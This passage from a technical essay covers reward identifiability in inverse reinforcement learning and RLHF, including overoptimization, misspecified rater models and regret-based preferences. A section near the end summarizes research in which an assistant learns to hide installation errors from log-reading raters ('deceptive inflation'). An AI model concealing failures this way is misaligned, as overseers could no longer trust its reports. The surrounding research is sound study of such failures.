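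Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to use a reward safely without identifying it. They wanted a program to perform as well as a human demonstrator at tasks such as driving. They could drive, but they did not believe that they could write down a reward for driving well. They assumed only that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ holds the unknown weights, the value of a policy is

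$$w^\top\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the expected discounted total of each feature. If the program's totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, their expected discounted rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every weight vector $w$ of length 1 or less. The program therefore does nearly as well as the demonstrator on the true reward, whichever of these $w$ defines it.

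The algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and searches again. When no weights give a margin above $\varepsilon$, some mixture of the collected policies nearly matches the demonstrator's totals. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee does not depend on recovering the demonstrator's weights, and the weights the algorithm finds may not resemble them.

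The limit on the length of $w$ matters, though. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) objects that the guarantee holds only if the features have their true scaling. Unless the feature totals match exactly, a large enough weight can turn a small gap into a large loss. If the true weight on collisions were 1,000, for example, a gap of 0.01 in the collision total would lower the reward by 10.

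DPO can also work with any reward in its equivalence class, because all the rewards in the class lead to the same trained model. Skalse and colleagues give the most general result of this kind. As long as the environment stays the same, unlimited data from most of the sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy. These sources include the behavior of all three agents they consider, noisy comparisons of trajectories, and trajectories labeled with their total reward. The main exception is noiseless comparisons, which give only the order of the trajectories.

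This is a good argument for not worrying about ambiguity in many practical cases, but it assumes that the environment won't change and that someone will compute an exactly optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues themselves question the second assumption. Real learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so how the reward ranks the other policies may also matter.

### Moving the cart to a different surface

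The cart on a frictionless track shows what can happen when the environment changes. Many costs explained its control law $u=-x_1-2x_2$, including those with the state weights

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Now put the cart on a surface that carries it towards the target at a speed equal to its distance from it. If $x_2$ is the cart's speed relative to the surface, the dynamics become

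$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=u.$$

Let $c$ be the off-diagonal entry of the cost, and keep the control weight at 1. The Riccati equation then reduces to two equations for the gains in $u=-k_1x_1-k_2x_2$:

$$k_2^2=2+2k_1,\qquad \tfrac12(1-k_1^2)+c=k_1(1+k_2).$$

The table gives the solutions for the two costs above and for a third from the same family.

| Cost at each instant | Gains on the track | Gains on the moving surface |
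|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2+2x_2^2+u^2$ | (1, 2) | (0.19, 1.54) |
| $x_1^2+2x_1x_2+2x_2^2+u^2$ | (1, 2) | (0.50, 1.73) |
| $x_1^2-2x_1x_2+2x_2^2+u^2$ | (1, 2) | (−0.24, 1.24) |

On the track, $2x_1x_2$ made no difference because it was the time derivative of $x_1^2$. On the moving surface, the derivative of $x_1^2$ is $2x_1x_2-2x_1^2$, so $2x_1x_2$ has the same effect as an extra $2x_1^2$. The second cost therefore gives position three times the weight that the first does, and the third cost gives position a weight of $-1$. If the cart starts one meter from the target and at rest relative to the surface, a motor that follows the third cost first pushes it away from the target.

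Suppose the first cost is the true one. From that starting point, a controller designed for the second cost incurs 7 percent more than the minimum cost, and one designed for the third incurs 25 percent more. Keeping the old gains of 1 and 2 would incur 38 percent more. An inferred cost can therefore be worth transferring even if it is wrong, although the error can't be detected from the track data.

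Jin and colleagues found a similar advantage when they changed how far ahead a controller plans. Their simulated controller had two state variables and planned 10 steps ahead. They inferred its state weights from eight observations and used them to predict its actions when it planned only 4 or 2 steps ahead. The cost had three unknown weights, but the control law had only two gains, so the weights were not identifiable. The predictions still had mean errors of 0.16 and 0.38, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 for predictions that reused the original gains.

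### Lucas's critique and rewards that depend on the outcome

Copied behavior fails in a new environment because people change their decision rules when their conditions change, as Robert Lucas argued in 1976. Cao and colleagues apply this to IRL. A reward that reproduces the observed behavior is enough for imitation, but predicting behavior correctly in a changed environment may require the specific reward that people face.

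An inferred reward can have the old decision rule built into it. An extreme case is the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which predicts that the person will exercise on 80 percent of days however the effects of exercise change. An economist who used it would make the mistake that Lucas described.

Skalse and colleagues prove how bad the problem can get when a reward is learned in one environment and used in another. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that for any true reward, there is another with the same expected values in the first environment and any chosen expected values in the second, for all states and actions whose transition probabilities differ between the two.

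In the sore knee example, any two rewards that average 5 explain the same behavior when the odds of soreness are even. If the reward is $-126.25$ for a session that causes soreness and $136.25$ for one that doesn't, the average falls from 5 to $-100$ when soreness becomes 90 percent likely. If the rewards are $123.75$ and $-113.75$ instead, the average rises to 100. Both pairs fit the original behavior, so that behavior puts no limit on how good or bad exercise will seem when the odds change.

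These rewards are implausible, and a smaller change in the odds would require even less plausible ones. If soreness became only 51 percent likely, an average of $-100$ would require a reward of $-5{,}245$ for a sore knee. A reasonable bound on the rewards therefore also limits the damage from small changes in the environment.

The theorem also requires that the reward can depend on the next state. If a session must earn the same reward whether or not it causes soreness, no reward can be shifted between the two outcomes, and the theorem no longer applies. But this restriction assumes that the person values the session equally either way. If they dislike having a sore knee, that assumption is false, and a fixed reward of 5 would reflect the old odds of soreness.

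Comparing trajectories avoids this problem because a rater can see whether the knee became sore. Unlimited noisy comparisons leave only two things undetermined: potential shaping, which preserves the best policy in every environment, and the rewards of events that were previously unreachable. So two sources of data that are equally good in a fixed environment can differ greatly in how well their rewards transfer to others. The theorem doesn't apply within a single chatbot answer, which involves no chance outcomes, but it could apply to a model that browses the web.

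### Five uses of a reward model

Even unlimited comparisons between all the answers to each prompt do not determine the prompt constants or the unit of reward. Whether that matters depends on how a developer uses the scores.

| Use | A different constant for each prompt | All rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Training with a KL penalty | No effect | Stronger preference for high rewards, unless beta also doubles |
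| Keeping answers above a fixed score | Can change which answers pass | Can change which answers pass, unless the threshold also doubles |
| Comparing average scores between prompts | Can reverse the order | Order stays the same |
| Adding helpfulness and safety rewards | No effect on the ranking within a prompt | Can reverse the ranking if only one of the two doubles |

Ranking the answers to one prompt is the safest use. *Best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, requires only this ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score equal to the true reward plus a constant cannot make best-of-n systematically worse as $n$ grows, because it ranks the answers correctly. But the ranking is safe only if comparisons link all the answers. Otherwise, two reward models trained on the same data may choose different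 answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt also leaves the optimal model unchanged when training uses a KL penalty, even if the constant differs between prompts. Adjusting beta, the weight on that penalty, can correct for a change of unit only if the unit is the same for every prompt. Suppose that the better of two answers deserves a reward 2 higher than the other, both for a poem and for a medical question, but raters are twice as noisy about medicine. The learned differences are then 2 for the poem and 1 for the medical question. With a beta of 1 and a reference model that produces both answers equally often, the trained model favors the better poem by 7.4 to 1 but the better medical answer by only 2.7 to 1, and no single beta can correct both ratios.

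A developer might also use a reward model to filter training data, keeping only answers that score above 1.5. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C to one prompt scored 3, 2 and 0, and answers D and E to another scored 1 and 0, so the filter would keep only A and B. Adding an arbitrary constant of 10 to both of the second prompt's scores would fit the comparisons equally well, but the filter would then keep D and E too. The comparisons therefore can't show whether D and E are good enough to keep. Selecting the highest-scoring answer to each prompt would remove the dependence on the constant, but if both answers to a prompt recommended dangerous drug doses, the developer would still keep the less dangerous one.

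Average scores have the same weakness. A chatbot that averages 2 on poems and 1 on medical questions may still be better at medicine. Comparing two chatbots on the same prompts is safer, since each prompt's constant then enters both averages and cancels. But the result can still depend on the units. Suppose one chatbot answers two prompts with B and D, and the other answers them with A and E. The first chatbot scores 1 lower than the other on the first prompt and 1 higher on the second, so they tie. If raters had been half as noisy on the second prompt, the rewards for that prompt would be twice as large and the first chatbot would win.

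The choice of unit has the most direct effect when a developer adds two rewards. Suppose one answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while another scores 0 and 1.5. Their totals are 2 and 1.5, so the first ranks higher. Multiplying the safety rewards by any factor above 4/3 reverses the ranking. For example, doubling them makes the totals 2 and 3.

If a developer replaced the safety raters with people who had the same values but were half as noisy, the learned safety rewards would double, and the chatbot would become more cautious even though nobody had decided that safety should count for more. This matters because the relative weight of safety and helpfulness determines which answer the user gets when the chatbot has to choose between a helpful one and a safe one. Yokoyama's rocket problem also raised the question of how to weigh two separate goals, but the weighting made no difference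 to how the rocket flew.

### Optimizing a reward that contains errors

Real reward models learn from limited data, so they also contain errors that more data would remove. The same kind of test applies to these errors, but the result is a matter of degree, measured by *regret*, the true reward lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that developers should judge a reward model by the value of the policy it produces, not only by its prediction error on the reference model's answers.

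A reward model can have a small average error on the reference model's answers and still lead to a trained model that writes mostly nonsense. Suppose that 99.9 percent of the reference model's answers have a reward of 2, and that the reward model scores them correctly. The other 0.1 percent are nonsense with a true reward of 0, which the reward model scores at 12. The average error is only 0.012, but with a beta of 1, the trained model would write nonsense 96 percent of the time. With a beta of 2 it would write nonsense 13 percent of the time, and with a beta of 5, less than 1 percent.

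*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The experimenters trained other reward models, the *proxies*, on its labels, optimized against them, and checked the results with the gold model. This makes the true reward measurable, although it cannot reveal problems that come from the raters themselves. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score kept rising. The decline in the gold score is called *overoptimization*.

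If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score roughly follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and its dataset. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero when $d$ is $e$ times larger, which means about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty can keep a policy close to its starting point, but in these experiments it didn't make the same distance more rewarding.

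DPO also has this problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described the results of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not help and may have made overoptimization worse.

One cause is that the policy stops producing the kind of answers the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by retraining the reward model every few updates, giving more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the policy's current answers. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks without new labels, but it requires knowing how likely the original model was to write each answer.

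How far should a developer optimize with a given number of comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simple model in which the rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within a KL divergence $K$ of the reference can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data impose a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and nothing distinguishes the remaining answers from the average. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, then

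$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

More optimization stops helping when the KL divergence $K$ reaches the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats. In best-of-n sampling, that increase corresponds to choosing from about ten times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With noiseless labels, the best achievable gold score followed the square root of $\log M$, which explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fit about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore stronger evidence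 for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The theory also assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about another, but real reward models generalize.

Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be poor for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced this to low *reward variance*, meaning that the model's scores vary little among the answers the language model is likely to write. Policy gradient algorithms, the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models, learn from these differences in score. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

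To test this, they trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters with several reward models, all normalized to the same scale. One, made by squeezing the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order, was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the gold model. The five ordinary proxies ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the language model's own answer pairs correctly, but had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, one proxy worked better than the gold model. With longer training, the gains from the proxies leveled off sooner and could reverse.

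A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, so they suit best-of-n but may miss properties that matter for gradient training. Razin and colleagues also showed that the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another, which likely writes different answers.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed that some reward errors speed up training. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all the others $-1$. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, training on the true rewards first concentrated on it and then stalled. Wrongly scoring it at $-1$ led the policy directly to the best answer. Errors about very unlikely answers made little difference over a limited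 period of training, but they can matter if training goes on long enough, as with the nonsense above.

Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Versions of ranking accuracy that ignore errors unlikely to do harm usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but no correlation reached 0.4 and some were negative. For now, it seems a developer who wants to know how well a reward model will work has to train with it and check the results.

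Whether to give credit for partly correct answers can also depend on the starting model. In another experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers taught it both. But in some other cases with an easy and a hard constraint, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

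## Testing the assumption about how people choose

Someone who wants to be fit may still skip every session at the gym. Suppose a session takes 8 units of effort and makes them fit the next day, which is worth 10 units to them. With a discount factor of 0.9, tomorrow's fitness is worth 9 today, so exercising is the better choice. But if they also count everything after today at half its value, the 9 becomes 4.5, and they rest. They still plan to exercise tomorrow, because the effort and the benefit are then both in the future and both halved, but the next day they face the same choice and rest again.

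An observer who assumes that people take their best action will infer that fitness isn't worth the effort to this person, and more data will only make the observer more confident. All the results so far took the choice model as given. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any such model can be completely accurate, since a full account of how preferences lead to behavior would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. An obvious alternative is to learn from behavior both what people want and how they go wrong.

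### Why behavior cannot separate goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this alternative fails without further assumptions. The paper models a person as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly still has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R)=\pi$.

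Any reward can be part of such a pair. If a person exercises every day, we can take any reward at all and combine it with a planner that outputs daily exercise whatever the reward is. A second construction is more troubling. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R).$$

If $p$ always chooses the best action, $-p$ always chooses the worst. So a person who loves being fit and chooses well acts the same as a person who hates being fit and always picks what they like least. Observing them in other environments would not tell them apart, because both would adapt in the same way.

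Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which both explanations are believable. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants Bob's money and the odds favor her. But she may instead want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident betting that he will. Her call is consistent with either reward, even though the two are opposites.

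When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. A few more lines would let a program for any pair that fits produce the policy too, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But it is easy to build a pair almost as simple as the policy, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Like Kreindler and Jameson's cost, this pair can be made to fit any behavior, so we learn nothing about the behavior from the fit.

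The true pair of planner and reward is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, and they assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short. The problem of opposite signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra lines of code. Simplicity therefore can't show whether a person is pursuing something or avoiding it.

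This ambiguity can arise when people rate chatbot answers. Suppose that two raters compare a confident answer with a hedged one, and neither can check the facts. The first rater simply likes confidence and values the confident answer 2 points higher. The second cares only about truth and values a true answer at 4 points, but believes that confident answers are right 90 percent of the time and hedged ones 40 percent. The second rater therefore expects 3.6 points from the confident answer and 1.6 from the hedged one, which is also a difference of 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both raters choose the confident answer 88 percent of the time. Training on either rater's choices produces a chatbot that sounds sure of itself, which would satisfy the first rater but mislead the second.

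### Adding assumptions about people

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behavior. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions include a judgment about what counts as a mistake. For example, assuming that nobody always picks what they like least would rule out the explanation that someone exercises because they hate fitness. Obermayer and Muckler made a normative assumption in 1965 when they left out the operator's reaction delay because they considered it involuntary.

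A developer could separate the two raters by showing them a reliable source and asking them to choose again. The rater who cares about truth would switch to the correct answer, and the one who likes confidence would not. But the developer would still have to decide to use the informed choice rather than the original one, which seems reasonable but can't be justified by any number of comparisons.

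Another approach is to learn people's biases from tasks whose goals are known. If someone is trying to score points in a game, an observer can compare their play with the best play to learn how they plan, then look for the same errors elsewhere. This works only if the errors carry over, but someone who puts off exercise may be patient in a game. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the choice model and the reward in two separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

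Researchers can also restrict the planner to a few well-documented types. Evans and colleagues, for example, modeled people whose discounting is steep at first and then flattens, much like the person who always plans to start tomorrow. Such a restriction can make new data informative. Suppose we allow only that planner and an ordinary patient one. A patient person who values being fit at only 5 also rests every day, so we can't tell the two apart by their gym attendance. We could tell them apart by offering a session for the next day that can't be cancelled, because only the person who plans to start tomorrow would book it. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong choice model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

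### Which errors in the choice model are harmless

Since some error will always remain, it helps to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test. Let $g$ be the way people really turn a reward into behavior and $f$ the way the observer assumes they do. The observer sees $g(R)$ and finds a reward $R'$ with

$$f(R')=g(R).$$

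The error is harmless if $R'$ is always equivalent to $R$ for the purpose at hand. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that maps every reward to an equivalent one. People's deviations from the model are therefore harmless only if they still behave as the model predicts for an equivalent reward.

Two rewards can be considered equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. They do so exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, a positive scale factor and the redistribution of rewards among chance outcomes. By this standard, misjudging how noisy people's choices are is harmless, because apart from the usual potential shaping it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

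A weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent treats the most frequent action as the best one. This is correct for the person who lets a coin decide on two days out of five, although the inferred strength of the preference means nothing. The inference fails both standards for the person who always plans to start tomorrow, because their most frequent action is the wrong one. Random errors are therefore often less dangerous than systematic ones.

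Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics can also matter. With a noise level of 1, every reward that fits the person who exercises on 80 percent of days satisfies $0.9b-c=1.39$, where $b$ is the daily benefit of being fit and $c$ the cost of a session. An observer who believes that the discount factor is 0.89 will instead accept any reward with $0.89b-c=1.39$. At the true discount factor, the advantage of exercising under such a reward is

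$$0.9b-c=1.39+0.01b.$$

If $b$ is $-200$, this is $-0.61$, and the best policy is to rest every day. An error in the observer's model of the dynamics has the same effect. If exercise makes the person fit only 99 percent of the time but the observer believes it always does, a fitting reward with $b=200$ also makes resting the best policy.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a very wide class of choice models, even arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, the discount factor or the dynamics remove any guarantee that the inferred reward is accurate.

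This result describes the worst case, and the example uses extreme rewards. If $b$ had to lie between $-10$ and 10, the error in the discount factor would change the advantage by at most 0.1, and exercising would remain the best choice. Limiting the size of the rewards therefore protects against small errors here, as it did when the odds of a sore knee changed. Comparing single chatbot answers involves neither a discount factor nor dynamics, so the remaining risk comes from the model of the rater.

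### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

When raters compare parts of a longer task, it is not obvious what they are judging. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two possibilities. In the usual model, people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. In the alternative, they prefer the segment with less *regret*, which here means how far its actions fall short of the best ones:

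$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*$ is the value of acting optimally from a state, and $Q^*$ is the value of taking a given action and acting optimally afterwards. Each model applies the same logistic formula to its own measure.

Suppose a driver gets a reward of $-1$ for each step until reaching a goal. One segment takes two steps toward the goal and another takes two steps away. Both have a total reward of $-2$, so the first model predicts an even split. But each step away is wasted and requires another step to undo it, so the second segment has a regret of 4 and the first has none. The regret model predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the steps toward the goal, which seems closer to what people would do. The models also differ in how they treat luck, because buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high reward but is still a bad decision,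 and so has regret.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length determine the set of best policies if people follow the regret model, even without noise. The segments with no regret rank highest, and they contain exactly the best actions. The summed-reward model can fail in three situations:

- Without noise, the comparisons give only an order. A gamble that wins $w$ or loses 10 with equal odds is better than a sure zero only if $w$ exceeds 10, but people rank winning above zero and zero above losing for any positive $w$.
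- If a task can end early, adding a constant to every reward may change the best policy. Adding 2 per step to the driver's reward would make it best never to arrive, yet comparisons of equally long segments would not change.
- If each segment is a single step, the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor.

However, the regret model also assumes that people can recognize good decisions. Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who watched a delivery van move around a grid of 100 cells. The participants had learned the rewards beforehand, including 50 for reaching the destination and $-50$ for hitting a sheep. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for the recorded choice. The regret model fit better, but neither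 model predicted individual choices well, partly because some participants reported no preference.

The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model when training sets were small, but both models always led to it when training sets were large.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge decisions but developers assume they judge sums of rewards, the reward model learns the *optimal advantage*, $Q^*-V^*$, which is the negative of the regret for one action. For example, an agent in a corridor with an exit at one end might receive a true reward of $-1$ for each step until it leaves.

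| Action | True reward | Optimal advantage | Advantage plus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step toward the exit | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stay in place | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Step away from the exit | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

Using the advantage as a reward does no harm here. Walking straight to the exit earns 0 in total, and any other behavior earns less. Knox and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same whenever the highest advantage in every state is exactly zero. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, so using it as the reward also speeds up learning.

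But comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish the last two columns. With the last column as its reward, an agent could earn 0.5 per step forever by standing still, so it would never leave. An agent that took the highest-scoring action at each step would still walk out.

Knox and colleagues suggest including some segments that continue after the task ends, with a reward of zero for the extra steps. In the corridor, a person who judges decisions would be indifferent between two steps toward the exit and one step through it followed by one step waiting outside. Both segments get the same score only if a step toward the exit scores zero, which rules out the last column. In simulations on small grids, adding such segments moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not exactly to zero.

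The paper also compared treating the scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, knowing whether an agent could gain by going around in a loop and whether the task should end could predict which method would do better.

Chatbot training depends on the same distinction when a conversation has several turns. A clarifying question may be less satisfying than an immediate answer but lead to a better one later. Training the chatbot to maximize the score of each reply will discourage useful questions if raters judge only the immediate reward, but it is correct if they judge whether the reply was a good decision, because the score then already includes later benefits. Knox and colleagues prefer the second interpretation because it explains why developers can ignore later turns, though their evidence about people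 comes from the delivery task, not from chatbot conversations.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also misjudge an outcome because they cannot see all of it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from a rater who sees only a log. The numbers below illustrate their example, in which half of all installations fail and a rater who sees an empty log believes there is a 25 percent chance of a hidden failure.

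| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 7 | Success | 7 |
| Installation failed openly | −5 | Error | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −8 | Nothing | −2 |
| Assistant skipped the installation | 0 | Nothing | −2 |

An honest attempt is worth 1 on average, while an attempt with its errors hidden is worth $-0.5$ but seems to the rater to be worth 2.5. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so with enough comparisons it learns these apparent values and trains the assistant to hide errors. The rater would prefer the honest attempt only if they suspected a hidden failure more than 62.5 percent of the time.

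Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy makes raters overestimate it more and scores higher with them. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might produce long logs that the rater doesn't want, because the rater would otherwise suspect it of skipping the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and training favors a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the favored policy must show at least one of these two problems. DPO has the same weakness because it fits the same choices.

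A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could sometimes correct for this. Let $G$ list the true value of every possible course of events, and let each row of the matrix $B$ hold the rater's beliefs after one observation. The comparisons depend only on $BG$, so adding $G'$ to $G$ doesn't change them if $BG'=0$. $G'$ must also be a possible sum of rewards for individual states. If only $G'=0$ meets both conditions, the comparisons determine $G$ up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

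The second condition helps because a state has the same reward wherever it occurs. Suppose a log is empty both when an installation succeeds silently and when the assistant skips it, and the rater considers the two equally likely. If the rater values the empty log at 3, the rewards for success and skipping must average 3, so they could be 6 and 0, or 0 and 6. But if we can infer from other comparisons, where the rater sees the installed program running, that a successful installation has a reward of 6, then skipping it must have a reward of 0.

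When an assistant can hide errors, comparisons may not determine the rater's values, however many the developer collects. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the rater considers both equally likely, the developer can learn only their average value, 7, from the comparisons. Even a developer who knows the rater's beliefs can't rule out values of 0 for an honest success and 14 for a success with hiding turned on, which would make hiding errors the best policy.

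Lang and colleagues tested training that accounts for the rater's beliefs in four simulated cases. It found the best policy in three of them, once by luck, while ordinary training found it in none. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as no ambiguity remains. This result is more encouraging than those about discount factors and dynamics, but a developer still has to find out what raters believe about events they didn't see.

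### How well Bradley-Terry describes real choices

The Bradley-Terry model fits any single pair of answers perfectly, because some reward difference always gives the observed share of choices. Testing the model requires comparisons that share answers, such as A with B, B with C, and A with C. In the earlier example, the preferences for A over B and for B over C implied that 95 percent of raters would prefer A to C. With 100 raters for each of the first two pairs, the prediction should lie between about 90 and 98 percent. Datasets with only two answers per prompt don't allow this test.

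Public rankings of chatbots do link many comparisons, since they give each chatbot one Bradley-Terry score based on votes between pairs. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing very few votes can change which chatbots rank highest. This is a good reason not to take small differences in rank seriously, but it isn't evidence against the choice model, because two chatbots with nearly equal scores could change places even if every voter followed Bradley-Terry exactly.

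How closely people follow a choice model also depends on how researchers ask them to choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) returned to the delivery task and tried to change how people compared segments without changing the rewards. Showing people each segment's regret or summed reward, or teaching them to calculate it, made their choices fit the corresponding model better. Changing the wording of the question had a significant effect only in some settings.

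The benefits of teaching were uneven. On a different task, participants who had learned to add up rewards still followed the summed-reward model more closely than untrained participants did, but those who had learned to judge regret did not follow the regret model more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder regret calculation had tired them. On the original task, participants who had learned to add up rewards made choices that fit the summed-reward model better, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that the learned reward is better.

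These experiments have limited bearing on single chatbot answers, because summed reward and regret predict the same choices between two finished answers to the same prompt. They matter more for conversations and long tasks, where the two models of choice differ.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that any two answers can be compared on one scale. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that people sometimes find two options incomparable because each is better in a different respect, as when one car is faster and another safer. They propose letting raters report this as a separate answer and extend Bradley-Terry to include it, which makes the model harder to fit. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a loss that is convex in the differences in value, so a search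 for the best fit may stop at a poor one.

An even split between two answers could mean that raters find them equally good, or that they can't compare them and pick at random. A small improvement to one answer, such as correcting a minor error, could help distinguish these explanations. If raters found the answers equally good, the improved one should win more often. If they couldn't compare them, the split may hardly change.

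The test with three answers can show that Bradley-Terry is wrong but not why. If only 80 percent of raters preferred A to C, each rater might be choosing in a way the model doesn't describe, or each might follow the model exactly but have a different reward from the others.

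## Learning one reward from people who disagree

Kalman looked for the cost functions behind a single control law. Developers train a reward model on the pooled choices of many raters, usually without giving it information about who made each choice. Even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled choices may not follow it for any single reward function.

Suppose that 70 percent of raters favor answer A over answer B by 2 units, and the other 30 percent favor B by 6. A rater in the larger group chooses A 88 percent of the time, and a rater in the smaller group almost never does. The share of all choices that go to A is

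$$0.7\,\sigma(2)+0.3\,\sigma(-6)\approx 0.617.$$

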